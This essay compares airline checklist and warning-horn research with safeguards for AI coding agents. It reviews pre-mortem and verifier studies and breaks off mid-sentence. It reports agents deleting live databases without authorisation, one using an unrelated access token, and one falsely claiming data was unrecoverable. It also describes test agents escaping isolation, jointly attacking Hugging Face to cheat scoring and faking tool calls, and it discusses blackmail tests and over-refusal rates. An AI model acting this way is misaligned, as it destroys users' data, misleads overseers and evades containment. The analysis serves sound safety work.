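Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical step and did not catch the omission with the checklist meant for it. The count leaves out flights that landed safely because a checklist caught a forgotten step, so it doesn't show that checklists work badly. The five may also mix checklists that crews ran badly with checklists they did not run, since Northwest 255 and Delta 1141 both fall in this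 period.

### What an observer saw on 60 ordinary flights

Berman, an airline pilot, rode in the cockpit jump seat on 60 flights at three airlines to see how crews use checklists when nothing goes wrong. He recorded every deviation from procedure he could see, however small, and whether anyone corrected it.

He recorded 899 deviations, or 15 per flight on average, with a range from one to 38. Of these, 391 were in monitoring, such as not watching the aircraft level off, and 314 were in flying and operating the aircraft. The other 194 involved checklists:

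| What the pilots did | Times |
|---|---|
| Skipped the first pass from memory and did the steps from the list | 48 |
| Answered without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 |
| Left out an item or part of one, or gave the wrong reply | 42 |
| Started the list at a bad moment | 31 |
| Recited the list without reading it | 17 |
| Did not call for the list | 13 |

The first row refers to do-confirm lists, which these airlines mostly used. Pilots who went straight to the card lost the second check on its items. They also missed the steps that were not on it, such as scanning the instruments for failure warnings.

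Crews corrected only 18% of all deviations. The share was 35% for flying and operating the aircraft, 14% for checklists and 6% for monitoring. When nobody called for a checklist, the other pilot suggested it in 10 of 13 cases. But crews corrected only one of the 48 cases in which pilots skipped the first pass. A badly run checklist is harder to notice than a missing one because it sounds much like one run well.

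First officers corrected 12% of the deviations that captains made while flying, and captains corrected 28% of those that first officers made. Berman could not tell whether the pilots who made no correction had missed the deviation or had noticed it and kept quiet. Air Florida's first officer did speak up, which first officers find difficult.

These figures overstate how careless crews are. Some deviations were sensible, such as delaying a routine call to listen to a controller. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. Checklists also helped crews catch errors. For example, an item on the approach checklist led one crew to notice that the captain had not tuned a navigation radio.

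Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated in well under 1% of the opportunities to do so. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, so the average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight would be about one for every 60 challenges and responses. Dismukes and Berman get a lower rate by counting several possible errors for each item. Either rate is low for human work, but an airline with 1,000 flights a day would still have about 3,200 checklist deviations daily.

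The study's main weakness is that it relied on a single observer. Nobody could check his judgement, he recorded more checklist deviations on the aircraft he knew best, and he had to use the direction of pilots' heads to infer where they were looking. As in the airline audits, his presence may also have made crews more careful.

### Looking without seeing

Dismukes and Berman call their explanations "somewhat speculative, but arguably plausible". They think some pilots answered checklist items from memory. A pilot who remembers setting a switch a minute ago sees little point in looking again. But the pilot has set the same switch on hundreds of flights, and the memory may come from one of those, perhaps only a few hours earlier, when the switch has not been set on this flight.

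Crew members can look at a switch and still misread it. On one flight, the first officer asked about the air supply from the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the aircraft. The captain looked at the switch and answered "on", but it was off. The researchers call this looking without seeing, when people perceive what they expect instead of what is there. A brief glance makes this more likely because it leaves less time to correct the expectation. Most students in Haga's pointing experiment missed the gap in the triangle in a similar way.

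A pilot who hears "flaps" may also answer "fifteen, fifteen, green light" out of habit without looking first, and may not realise they haven't looked. Habit makes reading a familiar list from the card feel slow and clumsy.

Laboratory work suggests that rarity makes this worse. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. Their participants were looking for the target, so such misses can happen without laziness or disrespect for procedure. The comparison with a cockpit is loose, because a pilot does not have to search for the flap gauge. But a wrong flap setting at the final check is also very rare, and each uneventful flight strengthens the expectation that the setting is correct.

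Interruptions can also leave a checklist unfinished. A pilot who stops partway through to answer a radio call often doesn't form a clear intention to return to the list, and nothing in the cockpit marks the place. When the call ends, the crew may be in a phase of flight when the list is normally finished, so they assume it is.

Pilots also get little feedback on their checking. If a pilot flies badly, the aircraft drifts off course, but if a pilot stops looking at the flap gauge, nothing happens as long as the flaps are set. Pilots can therefore become less careful about checking over the years without noticing.

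### Specific answers and slower checks

Specific answers did not expose the error at Dallas or in Washington. At Dallas, the spoken value matched the plan, so another pilot would have had to look at the gauges to catch the error. In Washington, the spoken value was accurate, so another pilot would have had to think about the weather.

Dismukes and Berman recommend splitting checklist items that cover several controls, so that each control gets its own reply. This would help with the Helios error, because a pilot who had looked at the wrong control would find it harder to say "selector, automatic" honestly. It would help less with a recited reply such as Delta's, which already named its parts separately.

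Their other main advice is to slow down. Berman admired a first officer who pointed at each overhead switch while calling it out, which drew both pilots' attention to the switch and slowed the pace slightly. The study did not measure whether this caught more errors, though the Japanese button experiment suggests it would. Dismukes and Berman also say that airlines tell pilots to be deliberate while pressing them to leave on time, and that just telling pilots to follow the procedures is unlikely to help.

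The evidence on hurrying is mixed. US investigators found that 55% of the flights in a set of accidents blamed on crews were running late, a much higher share than among ordinary flights. In the jump-seat study, late crews did not deviate more often than others, but there were only 15 late flights. Two extra seconds on each of 197 challenges and responses would add more than six minutes to a flight, so it makes more sense to spend the extra seconds on the few settings that can destroy the aircraft.

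Airlines can also move checklists to a quieter moment. One airline revised its procedures because crews had to run the taxi checklist while steering the aircraft, following the route and talking to controllers. Switching attention among these tasks had been a major factor in abandoned take-offs and aircraft entering runways by mistake.

### Horns and interlocks

A warning horn does not depend on the crew's expectations. The 727's take-off warning sounds if a pilot advances the throttle with the flaps, slats, trim or speedbrake in the wrong position. Pilots often report abandoning a take-off after such a warning, so these horns have probably prevented many crashes.

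Crash reports can make the horns seem less reliable than they are. A crew that forgets the flaps usually crashes only if the horn also fails, so the horn will have failed in most of these crashes. We can't work out how often the horn works by counting them.

Warning horns cover only the conditions that designers anticipated. In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues examined 200 voluntary reports of monitoring errors, most of which involved straying from the assigned altitude or course. They expected on-board alerts to have caught most of these errors, but alerts played a part in only 23 of the 187 reports that recorded how the error was found. Flight crews caught errors in 100 and air traffic controllers in 84. The sample was not representative, but it suggests that crews should not rely on alerts to catch what they miss.

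The Helios crew did get a warning, but on the 737 the horn for low cabin pressure was also the horn for an unsafe take-off setting, and pilots heard it mainly in tests on the ground. It attracted the crew's attention, but they had to work out what it meant while they were losing oxygen. Nowinski and colleagues give an example of a better warning, which calls out "Gear, Gear" when a crew has forgotten to lower the wheels. It attracts attention and also indicates what to do.

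An interlock prevents the dangerous action. On the 727, for example, the ground spoilers, panels that help slow the aircraft after landing, can extend only when it is on the ground. A similar device could block take-off power until the flaps were out, which would stop a crew that had misunderstood or ignored a horn. But if its sensor failed, it could block power to a crew who had set everything correctly and needed to climb away from an obstacle. A false alarm from a horn is usually less dangerous, because the pilot can override it.

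### A horn that fails silently

When a take-off horn stays silent, either the aircraft is ready or the horn is broken, and the crew can't tell which. Twenty days before the Dallas crash, mechanics tested the Delta aircraft's horn and recorded it as "weak and intermittent". They replaced the unit and returned the aircraft to service. The old unit worked on the test bench after someone cleaned its contacts, so it was unclear whether that unit had been the only problem. The NTSB later named the warning system's failure as one of two parts of the probable cause.

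Suppose that crews try to take off without flaps once in 100,000 flights, and that a working warning horn catches 99 of every 100 such errors. An error then goes uncaught on one flight in 10 million. If the horn fails, the rate rises 100-fold to one in 100,000, but the cockpit looks and sounds the same as before. A crew that knew about the fault could check the flaps again or refuse to take off.

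The crew may also have become less careful because they trusted the horn. If that trust doubles how often they forget the flaps, the risk with a failed horn is two in 100,000, twice what it would be if the aircraft had never had a horn.

Dismukes and Berman saw this kind of reliance with a different alert. Pilots must call out when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, which is about when a chime sounds. On 137 occasions, pilots omitted the call or made it only after the chime. The call is supposed to be an independent check that the autopilot is about to level off. If the autopilot is set wrongly, the chime may not sound, and a pilot who waits for it will not make the call either.

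More frequent tests limit how long a silent fault can last. Delta tested the horn at major inspections and at every fourth service check. If tests were 40 days apart, a horn that failed at a random time would stay broken for 20 days on average, or 100 take-offs at five a day. A test before every flight would find most faults much sooner, provided that it covered the whole system. Pressing a button that sounds the horn doesn't test whether the sensors would detect that the flaps were up.

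## Do AI agents fail for the reasons these practices address?

A take-off warning horn works the same way whether the crew forgot the flaps or misread the gauge. Practices that people carry out themselves depend much more on the cause of the error, such as letting their gaze wander or forgetting a step. An agent has no eyes and doesn't get tired, so a practice that works for train drivers could fail with agents, or help them for a different reason.

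### Three views on transfer

Some engineers copy the steps into the agent's reasoning. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, gives its agent written rules about destructive commands. Railway, which hosts software and databases, publishes instructions called "skills" that explain to an agent how the service works and what to check before deploying, as Abdelwahab describes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The best argument for this approach is that the model produces each step from text that includes what it has already written. If the agent queries the server and writes "orders-live, expected orders-test", that mismatch is in the prompt when the model writes the deletion command. The method also takes little time, since anyone can rewrite a paragraph of instructions in a few minutes.

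Others would train the habit into the model. A written rule works only if somebody thought to write it, and a checklist works only if something makes the agent start it. A model with a trained habit might look up a server's name even when no rule requires it, as a train driver who has pointed at signals for years does so on an unfamiliar line. Developers already train models to follow written principles. Constitutional AI is the best-known method, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, puts the Constitutional AI paper among the 12 with a high risk of bias. Training also rewards only what the trainer can observe. Kajita's participants kept pointing and calling under time pressure but began to skip the looking, and a model rewarded for writing "confirmed" might likewise learn to write it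 without making the query.

The remaining view is that designers should leave the agent's deliberation alone and put the checks outside it. Althoubi argues that a model can't reliably catch its own mistakes by introspection, so a small program should refuse doubtful actions before they run. Abdelwahab advises designers to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". This view is attractive because nobody has to know why the agent went wrong. If every deletion stays reversible for 48 hours, the harm is smaller whether the agent mistyped a name, held a wrong belief or ignored a rule. But an outside check, like the horn, covers only the dangers its designer foresaw.

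An engineer can combine all three, and Railway uses both skills and reversible deletions. But an engineer's time is limited, and how best to spend it depends on what goes wrong.

### Three databases that agents deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, an online coding service. On the ninth day the agent deleted his live database. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin had already complained of "rogue changes" and invented data, but he still seemed positive about the service at the end of the eighth day.

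SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment", wrote that it had "panicked", and acknowledged an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. It also claimed that recovery was impossible. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, and an article reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit did recover the data. The agent's false claim was a second error, and a dangerous one, because a user who believes it may stop looking for a backup.

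The model's statement that it "panicked" doesn't explain the deletion, because the model wrote it afterwards, in reply to an angry user. A language model that has to account for a disaster will produce the kind of account that people write. The reasoning and tool calls from before the deletion would be better evidence, but most of what became public is Lemkin's own posts, which don't show whether the freeze was still in the agent's prompt when it acted.

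Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data courses, gives a fuller account of a February 2026 deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, a record of everything it manages. Grigorev had just changed computers and had left this file on the old one, so the evening went like this:

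1. With no state file, Terraform assumed that nothing existed and began to create everything again.
2. Grigorev noticed a suspiciously long list of new resources and stopped it.
3. He told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied over an archive from the old computer.
4. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one.
5. The agent then proposed to run `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly.

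That reasoning was sound for the state file in use a few minutes earlier. But the old file that had replaced it listed the live course platform, so the command destroyed the platform, two and a half years of students' work and the visible backups. Amazon's support staff found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later.

In Reason's terms this was a mistake. If the agent had run a checklist before unpacking the archive, the checklist would have passed. Grigorev was a second checker, but he was primed like the nurses in Westbrook's study. He caught the error in step 2 by reading a list of resources, but missed the one in step 5 because he read an argument, which "looked logical". Terraform can list what it is about to delete, and he now reviews that list and runs deletion commands himself.

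The third deletion happened on 24 April 2026 and took nine seconds. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms, and an agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job on its staging system, the copy developers use for testing. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a mismatched credential and set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. To delete the volume, which held the live database, the agent took an access token from an unrelated file. The company had created the token to manage web domains, but it also permitted deletions.

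Crane and Railway, which hosted the database, disagree about much of the rest. Crane wrote a day later that the newest usable backup was three months old and that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab says that Railway has since recovered all the data and that narrower tokens existed, though the option wasn't obvious when creating one. Deletions made through Railway's website already had a 48-hour delay, and Railway extended this to commands sent by programs. Both sides have reputations to protect, but they agree on which command was run and that nobody had asked for a deletion.

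Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only, and that it had broken its rules. Crane treats this as a confession, though it has the same weakness as the Replit agent's. The rule the agent quoted also fits less well than he suggests, because it forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and a storage volume is not part of git. But another rule forbade guessing, so the deletion was partly a mistake about which system the command would affect and partly a violation.

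The approval question on the four-item list for the invented deletion would have caught this, because nothing in the instructions allowed a deletion. But the agent would have had to start the list. The list's pause point comes when an agent writes a command to delete a database, and the PocketOS agent instead sent a general-purpose web request from the shell, which a harness that watched only for database commands would have let through.

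### Human causes and their counterparts

Reason made his teapot error by mixing up two habits while his mind was elsewhere. Something similar may happen when an agent mistypes a path. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* mentions an agent that deleted a developer's profile folder while trying to back it up and attributed the deletion to a typo. But most errors that look like slips seem to come from how agents refer to things. In Althoubi's tests, edits that identified a function only by its name changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time, because some files contained several functions with the same name. The operator who confuses valves 12A and 12B makes a similar error, but through inattention.

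Edits by line number go wrong when lines have moved since the agent read the file. The agent can cause this itself by adding a line near the top and then editing line 200 based on its earlier reading. Althoubi's remedy, which refused any edit whose quoted text matched more than one place, let through one wrong edit in 8,320 trials. Because Althoubi shifted the files on purpose, the tests measure how much harm an outdated belief about a file does, not how often agents hold one.

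Rereading a name does not always reveal the problem. In September 2026, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told an agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned up the copy, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files. The agent could have read out each folder's name correctly and still missed the link, much as students in Haga's experiment could correctly say "triangle" and miss the gap at its tip. It needed to check whether each folder was a link. The developer's original post is no longer online, so the details are hard to confirm.

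Train drivers forget a temporary speed limit while they attend to other things. When an agent seems to forget a rule, the rule may be missing from its prompt, perhaps because the harness shortened a long conversation, or it may be there and have no effect on the next step. The PocketOS agent quoted its standing rules after the deletion, so they were probably in its prompt all along. Lemkin's freeze may have been missing, if he typed it into a conversation that the software later condensed. Repeating a rule restores one that has gone missing, but it is less clear what repetition does for a rule already in the prompt. If the harness saved every prompt, developers could check which problem occurred before adding another reminder.

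Haste has a weaker counterpart in AI agents. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume in nine seconds, but nothing pressed it to act the way a controller presses a crew by moving their aircraft to the front of the queue. Like a hurried crew, though, it took the first route that seemed to work, when it could have reported the mismatched credential and stopped. A two-second pause gives a person time to hold back a hasty response, but a model does nothing while it waits, so the extra time has to contain more reasoning or another query. An agent's speed matters mainly because nobody has time to step in. The cleanup that followed the junctions removed about 55,550 files in less than two minutes, and only some 7,300 of them were meant to be deleted.

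AI agents probably have no counterpart to fatigue. A model's internal settings don't change during a job, so it would process the 500th consent form the same way as the first if the prompt were the same. But the prompt may also contain the previous 499 forms, each followed by "yes", and a model that continues patterns could be more likely to write "yes" again. If so, the agent needs a new prompt for each form.

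The junior doctors in England left off their gowns because the consultant did, and agents and their users can defer to each other in the same way. Grigorev's agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Later the same project went wrong because he deferred to the agent. An agent that objected to every instruction would be useless, but one that never asked would still have deleted Crane's database.

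On the other hand, Abdelwahab says that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and make things worse. The cases are mixed. The Replit agent gave false information after the deletion, but the agent that followed the junctions told the developer at once that it had broken something, and the one that deleted a law professor's notes reported that it had deleted the files and had not restored them. Nobody has counted how often each happens, and the press reports disasters, so these cases can't show how many deletions an agent avoided by checking first.

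Still, the agents repeatedly made the same kind of error. They acted on an unverified belief about the state file, the volume or the folder, and then carried out their plans correctly. Pointing and calling does little to prevent such mistakes in people, but an agent can often find the missing fact with one read-only query. One command would have listed what Terraform was about to destroy, and another would have shown that the folders were links. So a practice that prevents slips in drivers might prevent mistakes in agents, if the agent queries the right property.

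### Violations: the Hugging Face attack

None of this applies to an agent that has the facts right and goes ahead anyway. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined about 1,300 transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

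They found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. The agents joined because they expected it to help them cheat the test's automated scoring, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. If a checklist had asked "Is this within the scope of your task?", many could have correctly answered "no" and continued.

One false belief did matter. The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had reached an answer. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents already had a method that would have earned full marks. If they had known this, they would have had much less reason to attack anyone. Correcting a false belief happened to favor better behavior in this case, but in general, an agent that checks its beliefs more carefully will get better at whatever it is trying to do. These agents had even developed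 rules for holding, vetoing and stopping each other's work on shared systems, much as a well-run crew would, and used them to coordinate the cheating.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also made a tool call appear to do something other than what it did, mostly in small tests. A supervisor reading a completed checklist from such an agent could not tell whether it had run the queries behind it.

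Deference may have played a part. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, and about a third of a random sample of 30 had at some point received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. This resembles the Osaka building site, where workers said they didn't point because nobody around them did. However, many of the agents were copies of the same model with similar tasks, so they might have made the same choice without influencing each other, which Swain and Guttmann would call high dependence.

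OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information, and the investigators relied heavily on AI systems to sort the transcripts. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often a coding agent would do anything similar on an ordinary job.

The attack is a problem for all three views. A checklist that the agent runs itself would do little to prevent it, and training had evidently not stopped these models. The agents also got around the barrier meant to contain them, through a shared store of software packages. Althoubi's checker is designed for agents that are faulty but not malicious, and leaves malicious agents to a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. Dantas and colleagues describe a study that blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both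 safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

### What each view predicts

The views lead to different predictions for each feature of the older practices, and researchers have tested some of these predictions. The results for pre-mortem prompts are in "Does imagining failure first improve an agent's actions?", those for written self-checks are in "Does a check the agent writes for itself change what it does?", and those for separate verifiers are in "Does a separate checker catch more, and what does it cost?"

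| Feature | Human cause | Agent counterpart | Copy the steps | Train the habit | Check from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying the state aloud | Wandering attention | Acting on a name or an old reading | Fewer errors if a new query supplies the answer | Fewer errors even where nobody wrote a rule | Fewer errors only if a program looks up the state |
| Short list at a pause point | Forgetting | Rule missing from the prompt, or present without effect | Works best right before the action | Makes the list unnecessary | The program that forces the pause matters more than the list |
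| Slowing down | Haste | Taking the first route that seems to work | More reasoning helps | Helps if training rewards checking as well as finishing | A delay helps if someone can still undo the action |
| Imagining failure | Overconfidence, reluctance to speak | Knowledge that the plan doesn't use | A prompt brings out real dangers | The model raises them unasked | No effect unless a danger leads to a block |
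| Independent second check | Shared beliefs, deference | A checker persuaded by the agent's argument | A second look by the same agent catches some errors | The agent questions its own beliefs | Works best if the checker sees the action and not the argument |
| Rest and rotation | Fatigue | None clear, perhaps a crowded prompt | Repeating the rules late in a job helps | Training on long jobs helps | Each check should start from a new prompt |
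| Barriers such as interlocks | Violation | Pursuing an aim the user didn't set | Little effect | Depends on whether training changed the aim | Works unless the agent finds another route |

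## Does imagining failure first improve an agent's actions?

A developer could add a pre-mortem to an agent with one instruction: "An hour from now, this deletion has done serious damage. Explain how, then decide whether to run it." If the agent then deletes the wrong database less often, there are three possible reasons. It wrote more before acting, and any extra reasoning might have helped. Assuming failure might have made it question something it would otherwise have taken for granted. If the developer also gave it accounts of real deletions that went wrong, it might have recognised the pattern.

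The reasons matter because they take different amounts of work to act on. A developer can get extra reasoning by asking for it and can add the assumption of failure in one sentence, but someone has to collect past failures, and a collection from one system may be useless on another.

### Listing harms or just thinking longer

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, had models list the specific ways in which answering a request could do harm, explain the consequences of each, turn them into constraints, and only then answer. They call this pre-mortem reasoning. One of their tests used 2,652 requests that would breach professional ethics in medicine, law or finance. Three other models scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5. The averages for three small open models were:

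| What the model did before answering | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 3.22 |
| Reasoned step by step | 3.21 |
| Read an instruction to be safe | 2.62 |
| Listed harms, consequences and constraints | 2.19 |

Longer reasoning made no difference on this test, so it can't explain the gain from listing harms. However, a plain instruction to be safe achieved more than half of that gain at a similar length. On a multiple-choice safety test, one of the three models, Qwen-3-8B, answered 76% of questions correctly with no help, 83% with step-by-step reasoning and 85% with the harm list, so reasoning accounted for most of the improvement there.

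The only test that involved actions gave the models tasks at a simulated company, where they could resort to blackmail or worse when their goals conflicted with someone else's. Qwen-3-8B did something harmful in 7% of runs with no help, 10% with step-by-step reasoning and 2% with the harm list. This is encouraging, but deciding against blackmail requires recognising that an act is wrong, whereas the agent in the deletion example has to recognise that it is connected to the wrong server. The benefit may also shrink in stronger models, since OpenAI's larger models had safety scores between 70% and 73% whichever prompt Kim and colleagues used.

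They also trained models to write harm lists, which allowed a stricter comparison. They rewrote 23,063 training examples to list positive goals instead of harms, kept the length and structure the same, and trained one copy of a model on each version. If imagining harm matters, the copy trained to list harms should have been safer.

On a test of exaggerated caution, both copies refused every harmful request and 98% of the harmless ones. The comparison therefore found no benefit from thinking about harm, but a difference would be hard to detect between two models that refuse nearly everything. The refusals of harmless requests also reveal a weakness in the ethics test, which contained only harmful requests. A model could get a perfect score on it by refusing everything, just as an agent could avoid deleting the wrong database by never deleting anything.

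Further training on a different model, with rewards for safe answers, reduced needless refusals to 36%. Directly penalising needless refusals lowered the figure only to 32%. People would probably soon stop using a coding agent that refused a third of ordinary requests.

### What a record of past mistakes adds

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, gave an agent a list of errors from its own earlier work. To make the list, they ran the agent three times on each of 100 research questions and kept the 32 questions on which some runs succeeded and others failed. A model compared the runs and produced 68 diagnoses, which it merged into four types. The researchers dropped one as too specific, leaving these:

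- The plan accepts an answer without checking it against every condition in the question.
- The plan persists with a tool that keeps failing.
- The plan relies on search snippets without opening the pages.

Before the agent carries out a plan, the same model reviews it against this list in a separate conversation. The reviewer may flag at most two errors, and only those serious enough to make the task fail. If it flags any, it revises the plan. When a plan stops working partway through, the agent writes a new one, which goes through the same review.

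In one task, an agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a personal website that had gone offline. After 14 fruitless steps, it planned to fetch the site's banner image from a web archive. The reviewer objected that the agent's web tool could not retrieve images, so the agent read the text of the archived page instead, found a link to a list of symbols, and got the answer. The objection helped because it concerned a limitation of the agent's own tool.

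The main test was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, the results were:

| Version of the agent | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 46.1% |
| Agent that criticises its work afterwards (either of two older methods) | 49.7% |
| Review before acting and re-planning, without the error list | 50.3% |
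| Review before acting with the error list, without re-planning | 51.5% |
| Review, error list and re-planning | 58.2% |

Without the error list, the agent that reviewed its plans in advance answered only one more question correctly than the agents that criticised their work afterwards. With the list, it answered another 13 correctly. This is the most direct evidence that knowledge of real failures matters more than foresight alone, but it is not conclusive because each figure comes from one attempt per question. If the two versions' results were independent, a gap of 13 questions or more would arise by chance about one time in seven. The full method cost 18% more to run than the plain agent.

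*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) puts knowledge of past failures into a second, smaller model. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, proposes an action, and the smaller model either lets it pass or writes a warning about what may go wrong over the next several steps. After a warning, the agent decides whether to keep the action or choose another.

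To train the smaller model, the researchers had the agent attempt each training task three times. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 compared failed runs with successful ones, found the step where each failed run went wrong, and wrote the warning that would have helped, using only what the agent could have known at that step. A second stage of training rewarded the smaller model when the agent completed its task.

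They tested it on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, and WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on copies of websites:

| Help the agent received | ScienceWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| The record of a similar task that succeeded | 70.2% | 73.3% |
| Warnings, after the first stage of training | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Warnings, after both stages | 78.9% | 80.4% |

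After the first stage, the warnings did hardly better than records of success, which mention no failure. Much of the benefit may therefore come from information about how the environment works, whether it describes success or failure. After the second stage, the warnings were clearly ahead, but the records of success had no equivalent training. On ScienceWorld, other kinds of advice from a second model did get the same extra training, and the warnings still did best.

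Predictions from a second model don't always help. Wang and colleagues cite Qian and colleagues (2026), who found no consistent benefit when agents consulted a model that predicts how their environment will respond. In Wang and colleagues' pilot study, an agent given predictions of the rest of a web task did slightly worse than one with no help (71.1% against 72.7%). They also caution that their model learned about particular environments, so one trained on school experiments would probably be little help with databases.

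### Warnings that change nothing

More frequent warnings did not reliably improve the agent's success rate. Wang and colleagues trained versions of their model that warned at different rates. On the web tasks, the agent succeeded 69.9% of the time when it received warnings at 15% of steps, 75.0% at 31%, and 72.3% at 39%. Results varied by about two points from run to run, so the exact best warning rate is uncertain.

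In the pilot study, most of the second model's predictions left the agent's action unchanged. Of the predictions that did change it, 77% warned of a failure or a dead end, compared with 29% of those that did not. When the researchers passed on only the warnings, the agent did nearly as well as when it received every prediction, with fewer calls to the model. But warnings tend to come when the agent is about to go wrong, so these results are better evidence about when to interrupt an agent than about whether predictions of failure are especially persuasive.

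The PreFlect reviewer interrupted much more often. Wang and colleagues report that it found a critical error in 74% of plans. The plain agent answered 46% of the questions correctly without review, so presumably many of the flagged plans would have worked. Two of the three error types accounted for 98% of the errors the reviewer identified, which suggests that many of its objections were routine. They may often have been correct, since plans do tend to leave out checks. A needless revision costs a few cents on a research question, but it would cost more if each objection sent a person an approval request.

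Longer lists don't always help. Kim and colleagues asked models of different sizes to write one to eleven lines of reasoning about harm. The medium-sized models stopped improving at about seven lines, and one large model did best with two to five and got slightly worse with more.

Listing risks by name may also have no effect on the answer that follows. In one example, a user asked Qwen-3-8B how to make a strong chemical reaction with kitchen items. The model listed risks such as "Enabling Dangerous Experiments" and then described mixing bleach with vinegar, which releases chlorine gas, though it warned against trying it. When it also had to explain each risk, it wrote that a direct answer could lead someone to mix household chemicals that give off toxic fumes, and it suggested baking soda and vinegar instead. One example is weak evidence, but the explanation included a specific danger that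 the model could avoid in its answer.

### Can a model tell in advance what matters?

A pre-mortem relies on the model to pick out the few assumptions that success depends on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability in forecasting in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They define a crux as a question on which a model's repeated forecasts differ and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. If half of a model's forecasts assume that an airline can raise cash and half assume that it can't, the airline's access to cash is a crux.

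Researchers had models forecast 59 college basketball games, nine times each, and 15 world events, about 30 times each. They compared the forecasts in pairs to find the cruxes, and asked a model to predict the cruxes without seeing any forecast. They then grouped all the cruxes by meaning and counted how many groups contained both a predicted crux and a real one.

For basketball, 13% of groups contained both predicted questions and real cruxes, compared with the 39% expected if the "predicted" and "real" labels were shuffled at random. For world events, the figures were 40% and 71%. The results can be worse than chance because the predicted questions resembled one another more than they resembled the real cruxes. Before one game, for example, a model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but one of the real cruxes was whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

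Asking for specific questions raised the share of predicted basketball cruxes that stated a number or other exact value from 32% to 97%, but the overlap stayed at about 17%. A developer who adds "be specific" to a pre-mortem prompt may likewise get risks that sound more precise but are no more relevant.

There are several reasons not to apply this directly to agents. A question on which forecasts disagree isn't necessarily a danger, and some of the predicted questions may have mattered to the outcome. Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally, so they can't tell whether the model missed important ones or trivial ones. For the world events, the model that made the predictions also lacked the web searches behind the forecasts.

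Cruxes drawn from a single finished basketball forecast came much closer to the shuffled baseline (19% against 25%). This suggests that an agent should write out its plan in detail and then check it for assumptions, as PreFlect does, instead of listing risks from the user's request alone. Comparing several plans might reveal more. But if every plan relied on the folder name "test", the plans would not differ about the database, and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

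### Two pre-mortems for one deletion

None of the three systems that look for trouble in advance tells the model that failure has already happened. Kim and colleagues ask how a request "could lead to" harm, the PreFlect reviewer looks for errors that could make a task fail, and the pitfall warnings describe actions that may go wrong. Their results therefore can't show whether Klein's announcement that the project has failed would help an agent the way certainty helped people produce more reasons.

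Imagining failure first plausibly helps an agent find specific risks to check. If a developer asks whether deleting a test database could do harm, the agent can answer that test data is worthless. If the developer instead asks it to assume that the deletion did serious damage, that answer no longer works. Either the database was not the test database or somebody needed the test data, and the agent can check both. But almost every such deletion is harmless, so the agent will nearly always be explaining damage that would not have happened. It needs facts to identify the few deletions that are dangerous.

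For the invented deletion, where the connection settings still lead to the live server, an empty pre-mortem might read:

> The deletion has failed. It may have targeted the wrong database, lost important data, or affected other services. To reduce these risks, I will proceed carefully and confirm that a backup exists.

A useful one might read:

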